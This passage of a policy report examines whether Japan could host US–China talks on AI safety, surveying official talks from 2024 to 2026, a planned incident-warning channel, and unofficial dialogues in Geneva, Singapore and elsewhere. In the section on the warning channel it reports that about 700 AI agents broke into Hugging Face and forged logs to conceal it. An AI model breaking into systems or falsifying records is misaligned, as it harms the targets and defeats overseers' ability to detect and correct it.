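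Contact resumed a year later on a much smaller scale, when ten Japanese and about twenty Chinese experts met in Shanghai on 27 and 28 November 2026 to discuss economic security and possible economic cooperation. The Genron NPO organised the talks with a different partner, the Shanghai Institute for International Studies. *Japan, China Experts Engage in Direct Dialogue in Shanghai* (2026) quotes Kudo as saying that private efforts had opened "the door to dialogue" and that he hoped governments would follow.

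The Genron NPO described these talks as the first in person between Japanese and Chinese intellectuals since Takaichi's remarks. That can only be true of bilateral talks, because experts from both countries had been in Seoul in July. Bilateral meetings that depend on a Chinese state body can evidently stop suddenly when Japan and China are in a dispute. A meeting with several countries and an American organiser went ahead despite the same dispute, but it was held outside Japan, so it did not show whether Chinese experts would still travel there.

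### AI safety conferences in Tokyo

Conferences on AI safety in Japan have instead aimed to interest Japanese researchers in the subject. The first AI & Society symposium, held in Tokyo in October 2017, covered topics from AI art to the long-term dangers of advanced systems. Krakovna, a safety researcher, gave an overview of the field and joined a panel with speakers from IBM and the University of Tokyo. In *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, Krakovna (2017) found Japanese researchers more open than Western ones to discussing human-level AI and consciousness, although most cared more about near-term ethics.

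At the symposium, Danit Gal gave a talk on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which also called for "robust AI safety and control mechanisms". She argued for international coordination so that countries would work with compatible ideas of safety. Krakovna, who wrote only about some favourite sessions, does not identify any speaker as coming from China. Explaining Chinese policy to an audience in Tokyo is useful preparation for a dialogue, but it can be done without anyone in Beijing agreeing to one.

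Conjecture, a British AI safety company, and Araya, a Japanese AI company, organised the more specialised Japan AI Alignment Conference in 2023. They wanted to get researchers in Japan excited about alignment and perhaps find two or three who would work on it. They planned for 30 to 40 people over two days but had 65, of whom 21 were from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online. The organisers had no separate category for China, so a Chinese researcher could have been among the online participants, but the event was clearly a meeting between Japan and the West.

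The conference had modest results. In a survey afterwards, 91% of respondents said they would recommend it to a friend, and nearly all the Japanese respondents said they had learned about alignment. An online group for people in Japan interested in alignment grew to almost 150 members, and Araya hired a researcher to work on alignment full time. Western participants got less out of the conference, and one reported that it had not helped at all. Some Japanese participants had trouble with the ideas because of differences in language and in basic assumptions about AI, so the organisers decided to use less technical language in future.

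That experience is relevant to talks between Americans and Chinese, who would face similar difficulties with much less goodwill. It also suggests that the logistics are easy. The organisers needed about three months, half of one employee's time, a tenth of another's, and a grant that paid for some of the travel. A small organisation can host foreign researchers in Tokyo if their governments do not object.

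Two local groups, AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research, ran the first Technical AI Safety conference in Tokyo in April 2024. They scheduled a second for 19 April 2025 and invited short papers on subjects from the inner workings of neural networks to AI governance. Their stated aim was to build up safety research in Japan. They offered most successful applicants a poster presentation and did not use peer review, which made it easy for newcomers to take part. Chinese researchers were free to apply, but the organisers were not trying to assemble a Chinese delegation or start talks between governments' advisers.

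These conferences make Japan's technical standing somewhat better than the state of its AI Safety Institute suggests. Some researchers in Tokyo now know the field and have contacts with its leading figures abroad. But the conferences were meant to help Japan catch up, and an organiser hosting the Americans and the Chinese needs people whom both delegations already regard as experts.

### Who in Japan could convene the talks

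The centre at NICT, the government research institute, has good contacts with American developers, but it is the least suitable of the obvious candidates because it works within institutions that leave China out. It supports the experts of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, and China is not a member. The centre's secretary general, Yuko Harayama, gave the closing keynote at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group meeting in February 2025. According to NICT, she spoke after 13 supporting organisations, which included Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce but no Chinese company.

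The United Nations University would look more neutral than a Japanese host. It has its headquarters in Tokyo but belongs to the United Nations, of which both China and the United States are members, and it also has an institute in Macau, which is Chinese territory. China wants the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, so it might accept an invitation from a UN body more readily than one from a Japanese ministry. The UN's involvement could also make the current American administration less enthusiastic. All this is speculative, because the university is not known for convening American and Chinese AI safety experts in Tokyo. Its guests would still need Japanese visas.

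Koichi Takahashi and other researchers set up the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit, in 2023 because they thought Japan was neglecting the long-term risks of AI. ALIGN collaborated on the 2024 Technical AI Safety conference and sponsored a public forum on AI governance in Yokohama on 30 June 2024. Takahashi helped organise the forum with academics from several Japanese institutions.

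The morning session in Yokohama was about the prospects and dangers of AI. According to the programme, OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024), Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was to speak at 10:30 and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences at 11:10, both online. Russell's subject was how to build AI that is provably beneficial to humans. Zeng's title began with "safety redlines", limits that AI systems or their developers should never cross. All five of the morning's speakers were then to join a half-hour discussion. Iida, the official behind the G20 and Hiroshima texts, and Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, were scheduled to speak later in the day.

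ALIGN and its partners showed that a Japanese organiser can get leading American and Chinese scientists onto the same programme about the dangers of AI. The scientists joined a public forum by video, so the organisers did not have to arrange visas for them or keep anything confidential. A few minutes of public discussion by video also gives people little chance to build trust. The International Dialogues on AI Safety and a series run by Brookings and Tsinghua bring American and Chinese experts together for longer talks, but neither is a Japanese initiative.

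Japan has hosted Chinese and American security experts, and separately AI safety researchers, but it has seldom brought Chinese and American participants together to discuss AI, partly because different people organise the two kinds of meeting. The Genron NPO knows how to negotiate with Chinese institutions and the International House has welcomed Chinese envoys, while ALIGN knows the AI safety researchers. An organiser could connect these networks by adding a day on testing frontier models to the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue when it next meets in Tokyo. The Chinese delegation would already have a reason to travel and its government's permission, so the organisers would only have to persuade it to bring a few people who evaluate models.

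## Official US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026, and where they were held

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva, Lima, Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen. They held all of the 2026 talks in the United States or China. They have often held economic talks in third countries, including several US allies, but not in Japan.

### Geneva, May 2024

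The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department brought a team of technical experts. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator played supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs.

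According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the American delegation wanted to discuss the most extreme risks of AI in detail, while the Chinese diplomats wanted the United States to lift its export controls. A "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would relax its controls on AI chips in return for Chinese safety commitments, made no progress. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the discussion was meant to cover military uses of AI but drifted into politics and trade. Since the two accounts differ on the intended subject, it is unclear whether the Americans had a single agenda.

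Afterwards the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans had complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese had complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. China also wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI, which the United States did not endorse. Both governments said they wanted to keep talking, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

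Geneva is about as neutral as a venue can be, but its neutrality made little difference to the talks. They went badly because of whom each government sent and what it told its delegates to ask for, neither of which Switzerland controlled.

### Lima, November 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum, to which both countries belong. The White House said they had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs notes that this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

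AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing this understanding. The talks may have helped, but MacCarthy and Schonander describe something looser than a negotiated agreement. In their view, each government already thought the restraint was wise and did not make its own restraint conditional on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest this as a model for later understandings on AI, which would avoid the need to verify an exchange of concessions.

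Peru's role, as the year's summit host, was much like Japan's when Trump and Xi met in Osaka in 2019.

### Beijing, May 2026

After Lima, official talks on AI stopped for about eighteen months. The second Trump administration showed little interest in restarting them and dealt with China mainly over chips. MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point was Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. The company gave no Chinese institution access to the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

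Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May produced the agreement to start a dialogue. During the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Trump sounded less committed, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

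AI Safety in China collected suggestions from several Chinese scholars on what the dialogue should cover. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. She proposed technical exchanges on evaluating models and exercises in which both sides work through an imagined crisis. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supported exchanges on testing and incidents, but wrote that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

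American analysts disagreed about what the dialogue was for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements to place some limits on China's development of AI and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, a consultant, hoped for a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines in areas such as cyber operations and biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both aims too ambitious. They wanted government specialists to meet regularly and compare methods for testing models, without negotiating.

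Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began after more than four months.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Two people briefed on the preparations described the American agenda to Reuters in early September (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). The United States wanted to cooperate with China on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It had also suggested that American and Chinese AI companies police themselves and share information to prevent such attacks. The Americans also planned to bring up distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of a stronger one. They accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, which China denies.

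The AI talks were one of the main results Chinese officials wanted from Xi's visit to Washington later that month. Scott Singer told Chen in an interview that the officials also worried that the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough.

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, had already acted as a go-between for the two governments, sounding out Chinese officials and experts on the American proposals. A third country hoping to carry messages between them would compete with people like Mundie, who have contacts on both sides and need no diplomatic arrangements.

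On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. They mostly discussed trade, but also "held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the eighth round of the two countries' economic talks and the first to include a dialogue on AI, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Chen's sources had expected a meeting only about AI.

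Bessent and He were each other's usual counterparts, so the delegations were better matched than in Geneva. But both men are in charge of economic policy, and the Chinese account lists no technical specialists. The two sides committed to talk again in about two months, and the United States proposed a system of warnings about AI incidents.

Four days later Trump received Xi at the White House, where they formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up the warning channel. The two governments published slightly different versions, which ChinaTechNews.com quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"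 dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text calls it AI.

The differences are small, and the shared content is more than the Geneva talks produced. Still, the two governments had agreed only to discuss "risks and benefits" and to set up a channel. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### The incident-warning channel

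The channel is meant to let each government quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its AI models. Bessent first described the idea in New York, where he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security.

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models, and forged logs to hide what they had done. If similar agents attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing could easily mistake the attack for an American operation. A prompt warning from Washington might persuade Beijing otherwise, or at least delay its response.

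By mid-November, the two governments had publicly settled very little about the alert channel. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert and what each side would tell the other. The governments also had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said a working system would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures.

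Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan also lacked any role for private companies. This may be the most serious gap, because the company running a model will often be the first to know when something goes wrong, and its government can pass on only what it has been told. In late August, weeks after the break-in, OpenAI and outside researchers described the forged logs at Hugging Face.

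Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a less encouraging record than the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, to which some people have compared the channel. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials tried and failed to reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok found it unclear how the new system would do better. The channel would be of little use if one side did not answer, and a government may be least willing to answer when it is angry.

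Warnings about AI would also differ from a call after a bombing. Everyone knew at once that the embassy had been hit, and the Americans wanted to explain why. With AI, a government might have to volunteer that a company in its country had lost control of a model, before the other side had noticed anything. It would have obvious reasons to wait. Sun is more hopeful because he thinks the two sides need only accept that they share some vulnerabilities, not trust each other. That is probably enough to set up the channel, but it is harder to predict whether officials would use it during a real incident.

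The US and Chinese armed forces are still working on a memorandum on crisis communication, which they agreed in September to conclude "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting that year's APEC summit. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

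In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication to guard against the risks of AI and keep it "under human control". He and Trump also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

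Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

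But the Chinese account of the meeting contains nothing about military decisions. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day, a natural place to record such an agreement. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the text published by Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not refer to AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how the military understanding would work. It seems best to treat the understanding as Bessent's description of a conversation until China confirms it.

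It is unclear whether the round of AI talks promised for November took place. It was still pending on 17 November, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not include a separate session on AI. Officials may have met on the sidelines without announcing it, or the governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. Neither would amount to the regular specialist meetings MacCarthy and Schonander had in mind.

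### Where the two governments met

AI was a small part of a larger series of meetings. The table lists the Trump–Xi meetings and the rounds of economic talks in 2025 and 2026, up to the end of November.

| Date | Place | Meeting | Host country |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Geneva | Economic talks | Switzerland, neutral |
| June 2025 | London | Economic talks | Britain, US ally |
| July 2025 | Stockholm | Economic talks | Sweden, US ally |
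| September 2025 | Madrid | Economic talks | Spain, US ally |
| October 2025 | Kuala Lumpur | Economic talks | Malaysia, non-aligned |
| October 2025 | Busan | Trump and Xi | South Korea, US ally |
| March 2026 | Paris | Economic talks | France, US ally |
| May 2026 | South Korea | Economic talks before the Beijing summit | South Korea, US ally |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | China |
| September 2026 | New York | Economic talks, including AI | United States |
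| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | United States |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | China |

None of the twelve meetings took place in Japan. Eight were held in third countries, and six of those were in countries allied with the United States. The Chinese commerce ministry also counts eight rounds of economic talks.

China is willing to send senior officials to an American ally. The European hosts are an imperfect comparison with Japan, since they are far from China and have no territorial disputes with it. South Korea, which hosted twice, is more like Japan because it neighbours China and has American troops based there.

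South Korea also had an interest in what the two presidents decided in Busan. Under their deal, the United States suspended its measures against China's shipbuilding industry for a year. The United States also promised, in the same passage of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), to continue working with South Korea and Japan to revive American shipbuilding. Xi came to Busan even though South Korea was helping the United States compete with China in shipbuilding, one of the industries under discussion.

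So Japan's alliance with the United States cannot by itself explain why the two governments never chose Japan. The dispute that began in November 2025 could explain the choice of venues in 2026, but not for the five earlier rounds of economic talks. Governments seldom explain such choices, but convenience probably mattered a lot. Trump was in Malaysia for a regional summit when the negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur, and South Korea was hosting APEC when he met Xi in Busan. Trump also stopped in Tokyo that week, but Xi had no reason to go there.

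### When they would need a third country

The United States and China do not currently need another country to host talks between their ministers or presidents. Trump and Xi may meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. As long as they keep visiting each other, they can add AI to the agenda of those meetings.

During the trade war in 2025, the United States and China held all their economic talks in third countries. They met in New York only after Trump had been to Beijing. A senior official who travels to the rival's capital may look weak at home if the talks fail, and meeting in a third country reduces that risk. If the current truce collapsed, the negotiators would probably go back to places like Geneva and Madrid. But a host country could not have done much about the long gap in AI talks before May 2026, because the main obstacle was Washington's lack of interest.

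A third country might also be useful as a host if more governments joined the talks. Sun has suggested extending the understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and Cai argues that global AI governance should not become a closed club. But wider membership does not by itself create a need for neutral ground. China hosted the three-way meeting with Putin, and the United States used its G20 presidency to host an innovation meeting in North Carolina around the start of September. There, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun. China also signed the meeting's Carolina Principles, which discourage governments from making rules specifically for AI.

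The most promising opening is technical work below the level of ministers. Specialists would have to decide what counts as a serious incident before the warning channel could work properly. Singer wants experts to compare how they test models for extreme risks, including how they organise red teams. He would exclude some information, including specialist biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous and the prompts that get a model to reveal sensitive data. He also wants the US government to involve AI companies because they know their own models best.

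This work would take many meetings and could not wait for presidential visits. If the two countries took turns hosting, some of the people they need might not want to travel to the other country. On 8 September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. An engineer from one of those companies might reasonably prefer to discuss safety testing outside the United States.

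## How Switzerland and Singapore host unofficial talks on AI

American and Chinese experts have discussed AI in Geneva since 2023 and in Singapore since 2025. An organiser in Tokyo would have to persuade them to come to Japan instead. Switzerland offers legal neutrality and Geneva's many international organisations. Singapore is not legally neutral, but its government runs the meetings and its civil servants help write up the results. Other organisers have held talks without neutral ground, in China or in countries allied with the United States.

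### Swiss neutrality and Geneva

The European powers recognised Swiss neutrality in 1815, and the Hague Conventions of 1907 require a neutral country to stay out of wars between other states, keep their armies off its territory, and apply any limits on arms exports equally to both sides. These duties concern war, so they don't cover a peacetime contest over chips and AI models. Chinese visitors probably care more that Switzerland has no military alliance with the United States and no American bases.

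Neutrality also depends on whether other governments believe in it. After Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022, Russia declared that Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Russia. If Switzerland followed American export controls on China as closely, China might also stop considering it neutral.

Geneva's institutions are also of practical use to organisers. The city is home to the International Telecommunication Union and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In summer 2026, the UN convened all 193 member states there for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings.

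That June, a delegation from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the Tsinghua University centre that Da Wei directs, spent five days in Geneva. CISS (2026) reported that the delegates took part in UN consultations on military AI and then in a UNIDIR conference. On 17 June they also held unofficial meetings with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. During the week they met China's disarmament ambassador and a Swiss foreign ministry adviser on AI.

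Because Geneva hosts so many UN meetings, the Chinese experts did not have to justify a trip abroad just to talk to Americans. Tokyo has the United Nations University but far fewer UN meetings, so a Japanese organiser would usually have to provide a reason to travel.

### Private organisers in Geneva

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a private organisation, has mediated in armed conflicts since 1999. It spent two years consulting American, Chinese and other experts, in person and online, on a code of conduct for military systems that use AI. The participants were academics and former officials with backgrounds in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. HD says it wanted to get away from public positions and see whether discreet talks could find common ground before these systems became too widespread to limit.

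The experts produced a draft code and agreed that considering restrictions like those in it could make the systems safer and reduce the risk of escalation, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*. This falls well short of recommending that either country adopt the restrictions. HD has kept up its Chinese contacts. In 2024 and 2025, HD and the Tsinghua centre co-hosted four dialogues between Chinese and European experts, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026).

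AI companies have also joined talks in Geneva. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and Chinese state institutions there, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, citing the Financial Times. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, led the talks. No one came from ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, so the Americans could not hear from those companies how they tested their models.

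Tencent and Baidu joined Google, Meta and Microsoft the following year to develop security standards for language models through the Geneva-based World Digital Technology Academy, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. Product security is easier to discuss than catastrophic risk because companies on both sides want customers to trust their products.

HD and the Shaikh Group, not the Swiss government, brought these experts together. Japan could divide the work the same way, with the state issuing visas and a foundation sending invitations, but it has no private mediator with HD's record on AI.

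### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government is much more involved. On 26 April 2025, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator that also promotes the digital industry, held a one-day scientific meeting on AI safety, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. More than 100 people from 11 countries came. The digital minister Josephine Teo (2025) noted in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* that a leading machine learning conference had brought some 8,500 participants to Singapore. Many researchers therefore already had a reason to be in the city.

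Eight scientists planned the meeting: three from American universities, two from Tsinghua, two from the Canadian institute Mila and one from Singapore. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), lists participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but none from the big Chinese technology companies.

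Several safety institutes also sent people, including Murakami and a colleague from Japan's institute, but nobody from the US federal government is on the list. Because officials attended and everyone contributed in an individual capacity, it was effectively a track 1.5 meeting.

The eight planners prepared a consultation draft using the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, and research agendas from companies and institutes. All the participants received the draft, and the writers revised it several times in response to written comments and comments made at the meeting. They aimed for "broad consensus", which did not require every participant to approve every sentence. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for IMDA, and none worked for a Chinese institution.

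The text divides technical research on AI safety into three areas:

- **Risk assessment.** Researchers need better ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, for instance by testing how much a model helps people plan a biological attack. They also need secure testing arrangements in which the tester cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see the tests in advance.
- **Development.** This means specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying that it does.
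- **Control.** After release, people need to monitor systems, intervene when something goes wrong, and prepare society for failures.

The contributors also identified "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing research. Their model was Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. In AI, competitors could share definitions of unacceptable risk, or warn each other that a new system could help criminals do serious harm.

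Leaving AI policy out of the text presumably made agreement easier. Americans and Chinese could agree that researchers should study loss of control without settling whether the UN or the G7 should write the rules. The Hiroshima code is more political because it is meant to get developers to change what they do.

### The second Singapore meeting and its results

IMDA held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, three days after Trump's visit to Beijing ended. Participants came from 13 countries, and Chinese institutions had a larger role than at the first meeting. They supplied five of the 14 steering committee members, up from two of eight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's three lead writers came from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing.

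The contributors also included staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their participation is probably Singapore's best result as a host, because Chinese companies know things about their models that professors at Tsinghua do not. It may be harder to repeat now that US agencies have accused Alibaba, among others, of copying American models.

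The 2026 text adds a fourth research area, preparing society for misuse and accidents, because attempts to prevent them had not been enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, making its actions traceable, and ensuring that people can interrupt it. The report discusses each principle in light of rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

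Less is known about what the consensus has changed. At the opening of the second meeting, the minister mentioned offers to fund research on the consensus's priorities (Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). She also said the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and a local AI safety group to connect the discussions to the UN's Global Dialogue.

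Singapore's leaders have since made larger proposals. In September 2026 the foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A month later the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). The 2026 consensus also calls for shared incident reporting, but it is unclear whether the meeting led to Wong's proposal.

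### Why both sides come to Singapore

Singapore is less neutral than Switzerland. It has let American forces use its military facilities since 1990, and it signed the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations. But it has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, and it remains open to working with China. In September 2026 it was considering an invitation to join the AI cooperation organisation that China has proposed, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Japan would find it much harder to consider such an invitation.

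Singapore has also hosted meetings more politically sensitive than talks between AI researchers. Xi met Taiwan's then president, Ma Ying-jeou, there in 2015, and Trump met Kim Jong Un there in 2018. Defence ministers come every year for the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference. A Chinese institution considering an invitation to Singapore would know of many earlier meetings there that did not embarrass Beijing.

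Singapore also has commercial reasons for hosting. Teo told the 2026 meeting that the country could not outspend its rivals on AI and would compete by being trustworthy. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". Japan's foreign ministry also uses AI diplomacy to promote business, and Singapore's example suggests that this need not deter Chinese participants.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

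The longest-running of these talks is a track-two dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and the Tsinghua centre have held since October 2019. It is not tied to Switzerland or Singapore. According to Brookings (2025), it had met 11 times by January 2025, first in third countries and then online during the pandemic. Each side kept a consistent team, as Guest and colleagues recommend. The organisers planned the next round for February 2025, alongside the Munich Security Conference.

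The participants' expertise is mostly in security policy. The Americans include Ryan Hass and David Edelman, both former US officials. The seven people CISS brought to Geneva in 2026 included its deputy director, Xiao Qian, and her colleague Sun Chenghao, along with a specialist in military law and a former teacher at China's National Defense University.

The two delegations exchange ideas about where their countries' policies could overlap, and their members sometimes publish together, as in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman described the dialogue as resting on "mutual interest" rather than trust. Both sides worry about an accidental conflict and about terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hass added that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others made quick progress.

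Any effect the dialogue had on official policy is hard to trace. The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons fits the dialogue's subject, but both governments may have favoured it already. Brookings and Tsinghua also could not get their governments to agree on an agenda for the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The dialogue had been running for four and a half years by then, but Hass called the official talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations.

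The dialogue has kept some knowledgeable people in contact through three American administrations. Chinese officials take it seriously enough that their ambassador in Geneva briefed the delegation and encouraged more academic exchanges. A similar series in Tokyo would need participants with equally good connections, and it might take years to find out whether those connections were useful.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

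The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together mainly scientists, with fewer security experts. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises them, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have led them. The first four meetings took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

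Each meeting produced a public statement. At Ditchley the scientists called for coordinated global action, and in Beijing they proposed red lines that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves or deceiving regulators (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025). In Venice they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai they focused on keeping advanced systems under human control and called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

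These statements are more specific about extreme risks than most official texts. They are also easier to agree on, because the signatories speak only for themselves and the organisers invite people who already worry about such risks.

Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang all sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore meeting. Singapore largely provided a place and a secretariat for people who already knew each other. A Japanese host could do the same, which would be far quicker than building a new network of Chinese and American scientists.

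### Meetings in places that were not neutral

American and Chinese experts have often met on ground that was not neutral. The table gives some of the main unofficial talks since 2023.

| Date | Place | Talks | Host country |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and October 2023 | Geneva | AI companies and Chinese experts | Switzerland, neutral |
| October 2023 | Ditchley | International Dialogues | Britain, US ally |
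| March 2024 | Beijing | International Dialogues | China |
| May 2024 | Thailand | Track two on AI | Thailand, US ally |
| September 2024 | Venice | International Dialogues | Italy, US ally |
| February 2025 (planned) | Munich | Brookings–Tsinghua | Germany, US ally |
| April 2025 | Singapore | First Singapore Consensus | Singapore, US partner |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | International Dialogues | China |
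| October 2025 | Beijing | Track two on the digital economy | China |
| December 2025 | Vienna | AI and nuclear energy | Austria, neutral |
| May 2026 | Singapore | Second Singapore Consensus | Singapore, US partner |
| June 2026 | Geneva | Brookings–Tsinghua | Switzerland, neutral |

Seven of the twelve entries are in China or in countries allied with the United States. The meeting in Thailand was part of an established series and took place around the time of the first official talks in Geneva, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In Beijing, former officials and experts from the United States and China discussed semiconductors, AI and telecommunications off the record for four days and agreed on joint recommendations, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). GCSP, a Geneva institute, held its own meeting in Vienna, where a related symposium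 was under way, according to its *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026).

These places were probably acceptable for several reasons. The International Dialogues alternated between Europe and China, so neither side had to travel every time. Munich already draws officials from both countries each year, so Chinese experts can go there without seeming to make a concession to Germany. The organisers were mostly private bodies, and the attendees had met before. Beijing was also on good enough terms with the host countries to let its experts go.

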